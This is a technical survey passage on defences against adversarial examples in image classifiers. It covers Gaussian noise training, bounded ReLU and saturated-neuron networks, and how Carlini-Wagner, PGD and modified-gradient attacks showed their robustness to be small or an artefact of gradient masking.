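Goodfellow and colleagues made this objection in 2014, before anyone proposed the defence. Zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the gradient that an attacker follows. They therefore considered noise a very inefficient way to prevent adversarial examples. Much of the noise has almost no effect on the loss, and some of it makes the image easier to classify. They described adversarial training as searching the possible noisy images for the hard ones and training on those.

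Noise training becomes less efficient as the number of pixels grows. In the linear unit, the worst change of 0.1 per pixel has 28 times the typical effect of noise with the same standard deviation (28 is the square root of 784, the number of pixels). For an image of CIFAR-10's size, the ratio is about 55. If noise shifts each of the 784 pixels up or down by 0.1 at random, the chance that it does even a quarter of the worst possible damage is roughly one in a trillion. In two dimensions, a random direction is often close to the harmful one, which is another reason the circles and half-moons made noise training look more effective than it is.

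Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the objection by training two MNIST networks on noisy images and attacking both with FGSM. For one network, they randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel. For the other, they added uniform noise between −ε and ε. The table compares the two networks' errors with those of the undefended and adversarially trained networks.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples |
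|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.4% |
| Random ±ε noise | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% |

Both noise-trained networks made their mistakes with about 97% to 98% confidence, as did the undefended network. This is strong evidence that noise training is not a substitute for adversarial training, but error rates measured at one large distortion can hide a modest increase in how far an input must be moved to cause a mistake.

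### From noise errors to distance

A network's errors on noisy images can indicate how close its nearest adversarial examples are. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, a change in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the answer, where n is the number of input dimensions. If the attacker can search a random subspace with only 1% of those dimensions, a change ten times as long as the smallest adversarial change is enough. These estimates closely matched their measurements on real networks, which suggests that the boundaries near ordinary images are fairly flat.

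Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put this in a convenient form. Suppose that the network's errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, and that the clean image is a distance d in front of it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The network makes an error when it exceeds d. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), so

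d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 there must be an error within a distance of 0.23. Typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image at that σ has a length of 5.54. A network can therefore classify 99% of noisy copies correctly and still have an adversarial example more than twenty times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

The same calculation for the 2017 settings gives the distances below. The noise has a typical length of 8.4 for MNIST and 2.77 for CIFAR-10.

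| Error rate in noise | d, MNIST, σ = 0.3 | d, CIFAR-10, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| One in a million | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| One in a billion | 1.80 | 0.30 |

Cutting the error rate on an image's noisy copies from 1% to one in a billion multiplies the distance by only about 2.6. Ten noisy copies are too few to reliably detect even a 1% error rate, because a network with that rate gets all ten right about 90% of the time.

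Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula. For each test image, they estimated the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, most images fell close to the predicted line. For one picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class was allowed, the attack found an "indri" error at 0.024, so the error rate for one class does not show how close errors in other classes are.

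They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not assume flatness. Whatever shape the errors take, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, provided the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half. The median distance to an error is largest, and equals this bound, when the errors fill a half-space. But the theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, and the clean image may be closer to an error or further away. A thin sliver of errors right beside the clean image would hardly affect the error rate in noise. A guarantee for the clean image needs a different classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies.

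The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD is an exception in the other direction, because it resists small L∞ changes but handles Gaussian noise poorly. Ford and colleagues found it only 78.2% accurate in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to threshold its pixels, which fails once the noise is large enough to push pixel values across the threshold.

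### Ordinary image corruptions

The clearest benefit of noise training is better accuracy on images degraded by ordinary causes, such as camera noise, lens blur and file compression, rather than by an attacker. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are versions of the standard test sets with 15 or more such corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, and one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, averaged over the five levels.

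| Corruption | Ordinary | PGD-trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Noise training helped most with shot noise, the grain of pictures taken in dim light. It did serious harm with fog and low contrast, which both shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels. This is probably because a network trained to ignore small random differences also ignores small real ones. More noise made the harm worse, and with σ up to 0.4, overall accuracy fell to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

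The gains can also be brittle. An ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise. Accuracy dropped to 10% when Ford and colleagues used the published version of the same test, whose images were JPEG-compressed after the noise was added.

Later work got better results by tuning the method. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues started from a network already trained on clean images, added noise to only half of each batch, and optimised σ. With ResNet50, a standard photograph classifier, this beat almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C, and they found that the choice of σ was crucial. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. Adding noise to as little as 5% of the training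 images greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images, while strong noise at σ = 0.5 began to hurt performance on clean ones.

Wiemann and colleagues trained on one epoch (a full pass through the data) of noisy images after every five clean ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Gaussian noise cut the mean error on corrupted images from 52.6% to 47.5%. With the noise corruptions left out, the error still fell from 47.1% to 43.2%, so the training also helped with other kinds of corruption. The error on clean images fell slightly too. On ImageNet-C the improvement was 3.4 points for a vision transformer but only 0.9 for ResNet50. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of several distorted versions of each image, reduced the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images to 36.9% by itself and 35.3% with Gaussian noise added. Noise is now a supplement to stronger augmentation methods and takes little extra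 compute. Researchers studying attacks also still use it as a baseline, for instance in Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*.

### A real but small gain in distance

Noise training moves adversarial examples further from the original input. Ford and colleagues measured the noise level σ at which a network's error rate reaches 1%, and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. On CIFAR-10, noise training and adversarial training each increased both measures on average, though noise training increased σ more and adversarial training increased the distance more. Rusak and colleagues likewise found that their noise-trained ImageNet network did slightly better under attack than an ordinary one.

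The half-space picture explains why the gain is small. When the boundary is two standard deviations from an image, 2.3% of noisy copies fall on the wrong side, compared with 0.13% at three and 0.003% at four. Beyond that point, there are almost no mistakes for training to correct, and confident answers on the remaining copies add almost nothing to the loss. With σ = 0.05, four standard deviations is a distance of 0.2. An attacker who may change each CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 can move the image 1.74 in L2 distance, more than eight times as far. Adversarial training at that distortion keeps producing mistakes to correct until the boundary is out of the attacker's reach.

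Training on noise has little to correct on MNIST. The ordinary network, which had never trained on noise, scored 96.9% at σ = 0.3, only 2.3 points below its accuracy on clean images.

Training with more noise would increase the distance to the boundary in proportion to σ if the error rate stayed the same, but the error rate rises. To put the boundary at a distance of 1 with an error rate of 0.1%, a CIFAR-10 network would need to train at σ = 0.32, where typical noise has a length of about 18. Ford and colleagues trained networks at several noise levels and tested each on new images with the same amount of noise. Accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25, although every network classified over 99% of its noisy training images correctly. Even at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%, which by the half-space formula puts an error within about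 0.31 of each of them.

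## The 2017 experiments and the attack that defeated the defence

The theory behind bounded ReLU and Gaussian noise training offers little assurance of protection, so the case for the defence rests on experiments. Zantedeschi and colleagues compared it with four rivals, at first on MNIST alone and later on CIFAR-10 as well, and it did better on most measures. But nearly all of those measures relied on FGSM or on adversarial examples made for a different network. Carlini and Wagner reached the opposite conclusion by running a stronger attack directly on the defended network.

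### Networks, rivals and scores

The main network was a small convolutional neural network (CNN), whose convolutional layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. It had three such layers, with 64, 128 and 128 filters, before the final softmax. Zantedeschi and colleagues also built a network with a shortcut connection, which they called a ResNet after the much deeper networks that popularised such connections. It had four convolutional layers, two of them with filters one pixel wide, and a pooling layer. They built two versions of each network, one with ReLU and one with bounded ReLU at t = 1.

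The noise settings were the ones described above. The rival defences were:

- feature squeezing, which on MNIST rounds every pixel to black or white before the image enters the network;
- label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1;
- adversarial training on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3;
- virtual adversarial training (VAT), which trains on the small change that most alters the network's output.

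Zantedeschi and colleagues did not test PGD training, although they cited the paper by Mądry and colleagues that introduced it.

Most of the attacks were variants of FGSM. Plain FGSM used values of ε from 0.1 to 1. Random + FGSM first added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05, then used the rest of the permitted change for an FGSM step. The random step is meant to move the image away from any sharp bends in the loss near the original, where the gradient may mislead the attacker. The original set also included DeepFool, with up to 100 iterations, and JSMA. The Carlini-Wagner attack was added later.

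Zantedeschi and colleagues argued that accuracy alone is a poor score, because it counts an attack as successful even when the altered image no longer looks like a legitimate input. They therefore added two measures of distance. One was a version of mean distortion, divided by the length of the image:

robustness = E [ size of the change needed to alter the prediction / ‖x‖₂ ]

The other measure, training set distance, was the average straight-line distance from an adversarial image to the nearest training image. Both measures are sensible additions, but their reliability depends on the attack that produces the adversarial images. If an attack changes images more than is needed to cause a wrong answer, the network looks robust on both measures.

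### What the cap did alone

Zantedeschi and colleagues tested bounded ReLU without noise by making FGSM examples with ε = 0.1 on each of the four undefended or capped networks and trying each set on all four. The table gives the percentage of MNIST images that each network still classified correctly. The diagonal shows the white-box results, where the examples were made on the same network being tested.

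| Network tested | Examples from CNN, ReLU | Examples from CNN, bounded | Examples from ResNet, ReLU | Examples from ResNet, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ReLU | 73.88 | 94.00 | 94.46 | 94.21 |
| CNN, bounded | 90.16 | 87.74 | 93.65 | 93.91 |
| ResNet, ReLU | 89.49 | 90.73 | 61.88 | 78.70 |
| ResNet, bounded | 88.26 | 90.02 | 75.94 | 58.51 |

Capping the activation function raised the CNN's white-box accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74% but lowered the ResNet's from 61.88% to 58.51%.

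This split matters for the explanation that Zantedeschi and colleagues favoured. They took the CNN's improvement as evidence against the rival idea that attacks work by switching off units the network needs. By the same reasoning, the ResNet's decline is evidence for that idea, although a difference of 3.4 points between two training runs may be due to chance. The ResNet also has an extra layer, one-pixel filters and pooling as well as the shortcut, so its worse result can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

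After this experiment they stopped trying to defend the ResNet and kept it as a source of transfer attacks, so they tested the full defence only on the architecture that the cap had helped.

The CNN's improvement against FGSM does look real. The capped version kept 90.16% accuracy on examples made on the ReLU version and 87.74% on examples made on the capped version itself. The white-box attack therefore did more damage than the transfer attack, as it should when gradients are informative. Still, a one-step attack at one distortion is weak evidence. FGSM follows a single straight line from the image, and if the capped network's loss bends more along that line, it will miss adversarial examples that a more thorough search would find at nearly the same distance as before the cap was added.

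### The full defence against FGSM

In the main white-box comparison on MNIST, Zantedeschi and colleagues increased the FGSM perturbation in small steps until the network's prediction changed. These are the results for the CNN under each defence.

| Defence | Robustness | Training set distance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 3.90 | 52.07 |
| Label smoothing | 0.152 | 3.18 | 37.06 |
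| Feature squeezing | 0.143 | 3.01 | 35.61 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 0.226 | 4.33 | 56.44 |
| VAT | 0.308 | 6.64 | 73.32 |
| Noise, ReLU | 0.440 | 10.36 | 73.96 |
| Noise, bounded ReLU | 0.471 | 9.31 | 69.56 |

The full defence raised the robustness score 2.3-fold, from 0.202 to 0.471, while no rival defence scored above 0.308. This increase is the strongest result in the defence's favour, and Zantedeschi and colleagues took it to mean that adversarial examples might become visible to a person.

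Nearly all of the improvement comes from the noise. Adding the cap to a noise-trained network raised robustness from 0.440 to 0.471 but lowered both accuracy and training set distance, so noise alone did better on two of the three scores. The table has no row for the cap without noise, which makes the cap's separate contribution hard to judge.

The figures in the accuracy column are unexpectedly high. An attack that continues until the prediction changes should leave accuracy close to zero, because the only images classified correctly afterwards should be the few that the network originally got wrong and the attack happened to correct. Yet the undefended network's accuracy was still 52.07%, so the search must have stopped without changing the prediction on about half of the images. On the noise-trained network, it must have done so on nearly three quarters.

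These failures also make the robustness score hard to interpret, because Zantedeschi and colleagues do not explain how the average treats them. If it leaves them out, it ignores the images that were hardest to attack. If it counts them at the largest change the search tried, the score depends on where the search stopped. Either way, the score does not match its definition, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example.

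The small benefit from adversarial training should also have been a warning. Accuracy rose by only four points, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had found a large benefit with a similar method. Zantedeschi and colleagues noticed that their result contradicted an earlier one by Tramèr and colleagues, and they attributed this to a difference in definitions. They made their adversarial examples on the adversarially trained network, whereas by their account Tramèr and colleagues had used the original, undefended network. They also suggested that training on a few specific directions reduces a network's ability to generalise. That may be right for FGSM training, but it is little evidence about adversarial training with stronger attacks, which was already the better version in 2017.

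### Examples borrowed from an undefended network

The widest comparison in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) was a transfer test with five attacks. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat made every adversarial example on the undefended ResNet and then tested the CNN on it. The table gives the percentages classified correctly on MNIST, which they presented at a security conference on 17 November 2017.

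| Defence of the CNN | Carlini-Wagner | JSMA | DeepFool | Random + FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.10 | 97.95 | 92.95 | 40.70 | 94.46 |
| Feature squeezing | 96.75 | 97.48 | 96.68 | 91.09 | 96.31 |
| Label smoothing | 84.81 | 95.86 | 84.58 | 20.28 | 86.79 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 97.71 | 98.62 | 85.91 | 49.77 | 91.86 |
| VAT | 96.11 | 98.26 | 96.03 | 74.35 | 97.53 |
| Noise, ReLU | 97.87 | 98.96 | 97.84 | 80.25 | 98.47 |
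| Noise, bounded ReLU | 98.03 | 98.88 | 98.00 | 75.50 | 98.08 |

The 98% accuracy in the first column is weak evidence that the defence withstands the Carlini-Wagner attack, because the CNN classified 93.10% of the same examples correctly with no defence, as the top row shows. The attack almost never fails when the attacker aims it at the network being tested. Four of the five attacks left the undefended network with more than 92% accuracy, so those four tests cannot show much about the defence.

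DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are especially poor choices for a transfer test in their basic form, because they look for the smallest change that pushes an image across the attacked network's decision boundary. Another network's boundary is slightly different, so it will often still classify the image correctly. Attackers who want their examples to transfer therefore require a larger margin. When Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet, a different defence, they required the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least one.

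Random + FGSM was the only attack that did serious damage, and against it the full defence scored 75.50%, compared with 91.09% for feature squeezing. Rounding pixels to black and white suits MNIST, so this is weak evidence for feature squeezing in general, but it does show how much the ranking depends on the attack. The drop from 94.46% under FGSM to 40.70% under Random + FGSM is puzzling, since random noise uses a limited change inefficiently. Zantedeschi and colleagues gave ε = 0.1 for the plain version and no figure for the random one, so the random version may have been allowed a larger change.

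Once again, bounding the activations added almost no benefit to noise training. It lowered accuracy under FGSM, Random + FGSM and JSMA, and raised it under the other two attacks by 0.16 percentage points, or 16 images in 10,000.

On CIFAR-10, even the transfer test showed little sign of a security benefit. Zantedeschi and colleagues reported that the undefended network beat the full defence under three of the five attacks, in one case by 77.79% to 74.78%. When adversarial examples barely transfer, a comparison like this mostly measures accuracy on ordinary images, which noise training can reduce.

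The published white-box accuracies came from FGSM and Random + FGSM, both of which take a single gradient step. For the stronger, iterative attacks, the accuracy tables only included results that used examples transferred from another network. Nobody had yet reported the results of running the Carlini-Wagner attack directly on the defended network, although the conference slides described that attack as the strongest to date.

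### An existing attack, unchanged

Carlini and Wagner tested the defence in November 2017. They could not obtain its code, so they reimplemented it from the description in the paper. For each dataset, they trained four versions of a network: one without a defence, one with bounded ReLU at t = 1, one with Gaussian noise and one with both. Then they ran their unmodified L2 attack on each version.

For each of the first 1,000 test images, they picked a wrong class at random and searched for the smallest change that would make the network predict it. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on every network. The table gives the mean L2 distortion, with the increase over the undefended network in brackets.

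| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 (5%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 (30%) | 0.66 (18%) |
| Both | 2.58 (26%) | 0.67 (20%) |

Carlini and Wagner write that the full defence gives an increase of 30% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. Their own figures give 26% for MNIST, and 30% is the increase for noise alone. The error overstates the defence's effect but does not affect their argument.

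The 100% success rate is weak evidence against the defence, because an attacker with no limit on distortion can change any useful classifier's answer. It does show that the attack was working properly and that the gradients were not misleading enough to make its search fail. The distances are better evidence. Measured with FGSM, adversarial examples for MNIST appeared to be 2.3 times as far from the original images with the defence as without it. With a better attack, the factor was 1.26.

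The two factors come from different measures and separate implementations, so they are not strictly comparable, but the error is in the expected direction. A one-step attack such as FGSM gives only a loose upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If noise training curves a network's loss so that a single straight step overshoots or goes in the wrong direction, the FGSM distance will grow much more than the true distance.

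The attack needed no changes because the defence adds no obstacle at test time. Noise is present only during training, so the attacker faces an ordinary network with fixed weights. Bounded ReLU is flat above its cap, but gradients still pass through every unit below it. MagNet, by contrast, screens images with a detector and then repairs them with an auto-encoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner had to include both components in the quantity they minimised.

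The separate rows also show how much bounded ReLU contributes, which the 2017 tables had left unclear. Without noise, bounded ReLU increased the distance by 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. Adding it to noise training lowered the MNIST distance from 2.66 to 2.58 and raised the CIFAR-10 distance from 0.66 to 0.67. Carlini and Wagner concluded that bounded ReLU gives some increase when used alone but does not help a network trained on noise. Even the small increase is uncertain, because they reported only one network of each kind and no measure of how much the distance varies between training runs.

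That variation could easily be larger than the defence's effect. The same paper breaks three defences and compares each with its own undefended CIFAR-10 network. Under the same attack with random targets, the mean distortions for the undefended networks were 0.30, 0.43 and 0.56. Two undefended networks can thus differ by 0.26, whereas the full defence added 0.11. A different architecture or training recipe might have added as much robustness as the Gaussian noise and the bounded ReLU together.

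Carlini and Wagner's reconstruction of the defence differed from the original in its training data. They trained on noisy images with fresh noise for each one, whereas Zantedeschi and colleagues used ten noisy copies alongside the clean images. Fresh noise makes the training data more varied, so it probably did not weaken the defence, though leaving out the clean images could have reduced accuracy somewhat. Carlini and Wagner's short paper does not describe the architecture of the networks or report their accuracy on clean images. But for the original claim to hold, these details would have to explain the gap between a gain of about a quarter and one of well over double. That seems unlikely, especially since a later group, using a different network and attack, also found the noise-trained network easy to fool.

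Carlini and Wagner contrasted the result with adversarial training, which they said increases distortion significantly more. All three defences they broke gave about the same benefit, roughly 30% by their estimate, even though the other two repair the input instead of capping activations or training with noise.

### Could a person see the attack?

Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed only that their defence would make the change needed for an attack visible, so that is the standard for judging the refutation.

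Their evidence was a set of pictures. The version in the conference slides compares the smallest successful changes with and without the defence for FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA, but not for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The changes for the defended network may well be plain to see in those pictures, particularly for FGSM, which shifts every pixel by the same amount and so covers a digit's black background with grey speckles. But a picture of an FGSM example can't establish that such visible changes are "needed", because that depends on the smallest change that any attack can find.

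Against the full defence on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack uses a distortion of 0.67. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, this changes each value by 0.012, or about 3.1 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The figure for the undefended network is about 2.6 steps, so the defence forces the attacker to change each value by an extra half step, which no one will notice in a photograph.

MNIST images are smaller and starker, so changes are easier to see. A distortion of 2.58 is equivalent to turning between six and seven pixels from black to white, while the distortion needed for the undefended network is equivalent to turning about four. Someone looking for faint marks on the black background might find them in the adversarial images for either network. Carlini and Wagner printed original digits and photographs beside their adversarial versions and concluded that the attacks were no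 more visible than attacks on an undefended network.

These distances also overstate the safety of the defended network, because the attacker had to reach a wrong class chosen at random rather than the easiest one to reach. The distances are small compared with the training noise, which was typically about four times as long as the adversarial change on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as long on MNIST.

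### Noise alone, under PGD

Carlini and Wagner measured how much an image has to change before the network misclassifies it. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, measured accuracy at a fixed distortion instead. They mainly studied combining noise with penalties on the logits, but an appendix includes MNIST networks trained with Gaussian noise as the only defence.

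They allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The white-box attack was PGD with 40 steps and a random start. They ran it once on the usual cross-entropy loss and once on a loss built from the logits, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. For the transfer attacks, they made examples on an undefended network. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

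| Training | Clean images | White-box PGD, cross-entropy | White-box PGD, logits | Transfer FGSM | Transfer PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 99.42 | 2.90 | 1.06 | 78.67 | 80.67 |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.23 | 11.75 | 19.64 | 87.57 | 89.71 |
| Noise, σ = 0.7 | 99.08 | 13.68 | 22.95 | 87.53 | 89.14 |
| Noise, σ = 1.0 | 98.17 | 1.85 | 9.33 | 82.19 | 83.09 |
| PGD examples | 98.8 | 93.20 | 93.9 | 96.08 | 96.81 |

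At σ = 0.3, the setting Zantedeschi and colleagues used, the network classified about 80% of images correctly under transfer attacks but only about 3% under white-box PGD, and about 1% when PGD used the logit loss. Another network trained with the same settings gave almost the same results. More noise helped up to a point, but the best white-box accuracy against cross-entropy was below 14%, and the benefit was gone at σ = 1.0. The PGD-trained network's accuracy stayed over 93%.

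Shafahi and colleagues concluded that noise alone helps against black-box attacks but does not significantly help against white-box ones. The transfer result is real, since a network trained with mild label smoothing and no noise scored only 24% to 29% under the same transfer attacks.

The earlier linear unit, with 784 weights of size 0.05 and a margin of 4.6, is enough to show how one network can do so well on one test and so badly on the other. A white-box attacker who may change each pixel by 0.3 pushes every one of them in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by

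0.3 × 784 × 0.05 ≈ 11.8,

which is far more than enough. A transfer attacker has to guess the directions from another network. Suppose that the guess is right for a share s of the pixels. The remaining pixels then move the wrong way and push the margin back up, so the net fall is

11.8 × (2s − 1).

Random guessing gives s = 0.5 and, on average, no fall in the margin. At s = 0.65 the margin falls by 3.5 and the unit's output is still correct. The transfer attack succeeds only when the guess is right for at least about 70% of the pixels.

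If training doubles the margin to 9.2 without changing the size of the weights, the white-box attack still succeeds easily, because 11.8 exceeds 9.2. But the transfer attack now has to guess right for 89% of the pixels, and another network's gradient is unlikely to be that accurate. A moderate improvement can therefore stop a transfer attack without stopping a white-box one. Noise training seems to widen the margin in a similar way. Shafahi and colleagues traced its modest effect mostly to a wider gap between the logits, along with a slight fall in how strongly that gap responds to the pixels.

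The distances Carlini and Wagner measured are consistent with this. An attacker who may change each of 784 pixels by up to 0.3 can move an image as far as 8.4 in L2 distance, while Carlini and Wagner's attack on a noise-trained network needed 2.66 on average. The two numbers do not convert exactly, because L2 and L∞ attacks spread their changes differently, but the gap is large. Raising the required distance from about 2 to 2.7 therefore makes hardly any difference to such an attacker.

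These noise-only results show no sign of gradient masking. The white-box attack did far better than the transfer attack, as expected when gradients are not masked. The attacker could find adversarial examples by following the network's gradients.

The transfer figures probably overstate the defence's robustness as well. Both Zantedeschi and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues made their MNIST transfer examples on an undefended network, but an attacker who suspects noise training can train a substitute on noisy images too. The substitute's gradients should then resemble the target's more closely, which raises s. Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet this way. They trained their own copies of the defence, made examples that fooled those copies, and succeeded against the real one at least 99% of the time without access to its parameters. They recommended that anyone claiming security against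 an attacker with partial knowledge test it with examples made on a copy of the defence, and that everyone else try an adaptive white-box attack before claiming robustness.

### After the refutation

Zantedeschi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. All three later helped write the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, IBM's open-source library of attacks and defences. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes Gaussian augmentation as a standard technique that researchers have also used to improve robustness, and calls its independence from the attack strategy an important advantage. The description does not mention the refutation. The library does include the Carlini-Wagner attack, so any user can repeat the test.

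The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's current *art.defences.preprocessor* documentation neutrally describes Gaussian noise augmentation as a way to add noisy copies to a dataset or replace the originals with them. The entries for feature squeezing, label smoothing and several other defences include a reminder to keep the limitations of defences in mind, but the entry for Gaussian noise does not. The method's default is one noisy copy per image with σ = 1.0. That is more than three times the noise used on MNIST in 2017 and twenty times the noise used on CIFAR-10 if pixels range from 0 to 1, but almost no noise if they range from 0 to 255.

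## Saturated neurons and misleading gradients

Bounded ReLU is flat above its cap, so a unit past the cap has zero gradient and gives a gradient-following attacker no information. Few units in an ordinary network exceed the cap. Earlier in 2017, two Stanford researchers took the idea to an extreme by training networks to keep their neurons in the flat parts of the activation function. These networks seemed to withstand attacks better than adversarially trained ones, but rounding error was probably the main reason.

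### Training neurons to saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) took the idea from biology. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, they point out that parts of a real neuron's branching input fibres act like switches, so the neuron can sum only tens or hundreds of signals linearly. An artificial neuron often sums far more, and Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to these long linear sums. If artificial neurons also behaved like switches, a small change in the pixels might not affect their output.

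To produce such neurons, they added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ φ(h), summed over the pre-activations h of every layer

Here φ(h) is the distance from h to the nearest flat part of the activation function. ReLU is flat below zero, so φ(h) = max(0, h), and the penalty pushes units to switch off. A sigmoid s(h) never becomes completely flat, so they penalised its slope instead, s(h)(1 − s(h)), which is ¼ in the middle and shrinks towards zero at both ends. They did not test bounded ReLU. Under the same rule, its penalty would be the smaller of h and t − h between 0 and the cap t, and zero elsewhere. This would push units down to zero or up past the cap.

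The table gives their results on MNIST, as percentages of images classified correctly. The FGSM examples have ε = 0.25.

| Network | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, FGSM | FGSM-trained, clean | FGSM-trained, FGSM | Saturated, clean | Saturated, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6 | 0 | 92.27 | 81.71 | 97.01 | 94.43 |
| ReLU | 98.1 | 0.41 | 92.29 | 91.04 | 95.24 | 94.59 |
| CNN | 99.35 | 5.62 | 99.32 | 83.83 | 99.33 | 98.45 |

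The saturated networks outperformed adversarial training in all three cases without being trained on adversarial examples. The convolutional network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when FGSM shifted pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white.

Iterative attacks did not do much better. Nayebi and Ganguli tried to make the sigmoid network mistake one chosen digit for another, with no limit on distortion. Some attempts, such as turning a 3 into a 7, failed even after 30 million steps. An attack that also estimates the curvature of the loss failed in most cases to fool the sigmoid network within 1,000 iterations, while it usually fooled the ordinary network in one or two.

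They explained this by following the network's output along a straight line from one digit to another. In the saturated network, the output hardly moved for long stretches and then jumped, and they expected gradient-based attackers to have trouble crossing the flat stretches. This fairly describes gradient masking. A flat stretch stops an attacker who needs a slope to follow, but the jump may still be close by. The 30 million failed steps were also a sign that the attack itself was flawed, since an attacker with no limit on distortion can simply draw a 7.

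Nayebi and Ganguli also had an argument that does not depend on flat regions. Take a linear classifier that compares an image with two perpendicular prototypes, w₁ and w₂, and suppose the image is w₁ itself. The smallest L∞ change that causes an error is

ε = ‖w₁‖² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. For a given length, this sum is large when a vector has many small entries and small when a few large entries dominate. The saturated networks had learned weights of the second sort. In a simulation with random weights, making the distribution more uneven in this way raised the required change by almost 40% relative to the typical size of the input's entries. This is a legitimate mechanism, at least for linear classifiers and L∞ attacks, but it is far too weak to explain a rise in accuracy from 0 to 94%.

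### Gradients that round to zero

In April 2017, Brendel and Bethge published a short reply, *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They did not have the original code, so they trained their own three-layer networks with the same penalty. They reproduced the apparent robustness and then examined the networks' gradients.

In the saturated sigmoid network, over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. The remaining entries were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than usual. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left these images unchanged. The network's 96.6% accuracy measured under attack was therefore mostly its accuracy on clean images.

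The zeros come from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. At a pre-activation of 40, the true slope of a sigmoid is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Its output differs from 1 by about the same amount, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 and the computed slope is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Dividing the pre-activation by ten gives an output of 0.982 and a slope of about 0.018. The neuron is still almost fully on, but the computed slope is no longer zero and gives a direction for descent.

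Brendel and Bethge used this to build an attack. They made a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, computed the FGSM perturbation on the copy, and applied it to the original.

| Network | Clean images | FGSM | FGSM with usable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98 | 2.5 | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7 | 0.2 | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

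A single step in the right direction was enough to reduce the sigmoid network's accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7%, slightly below the ordinary network's.

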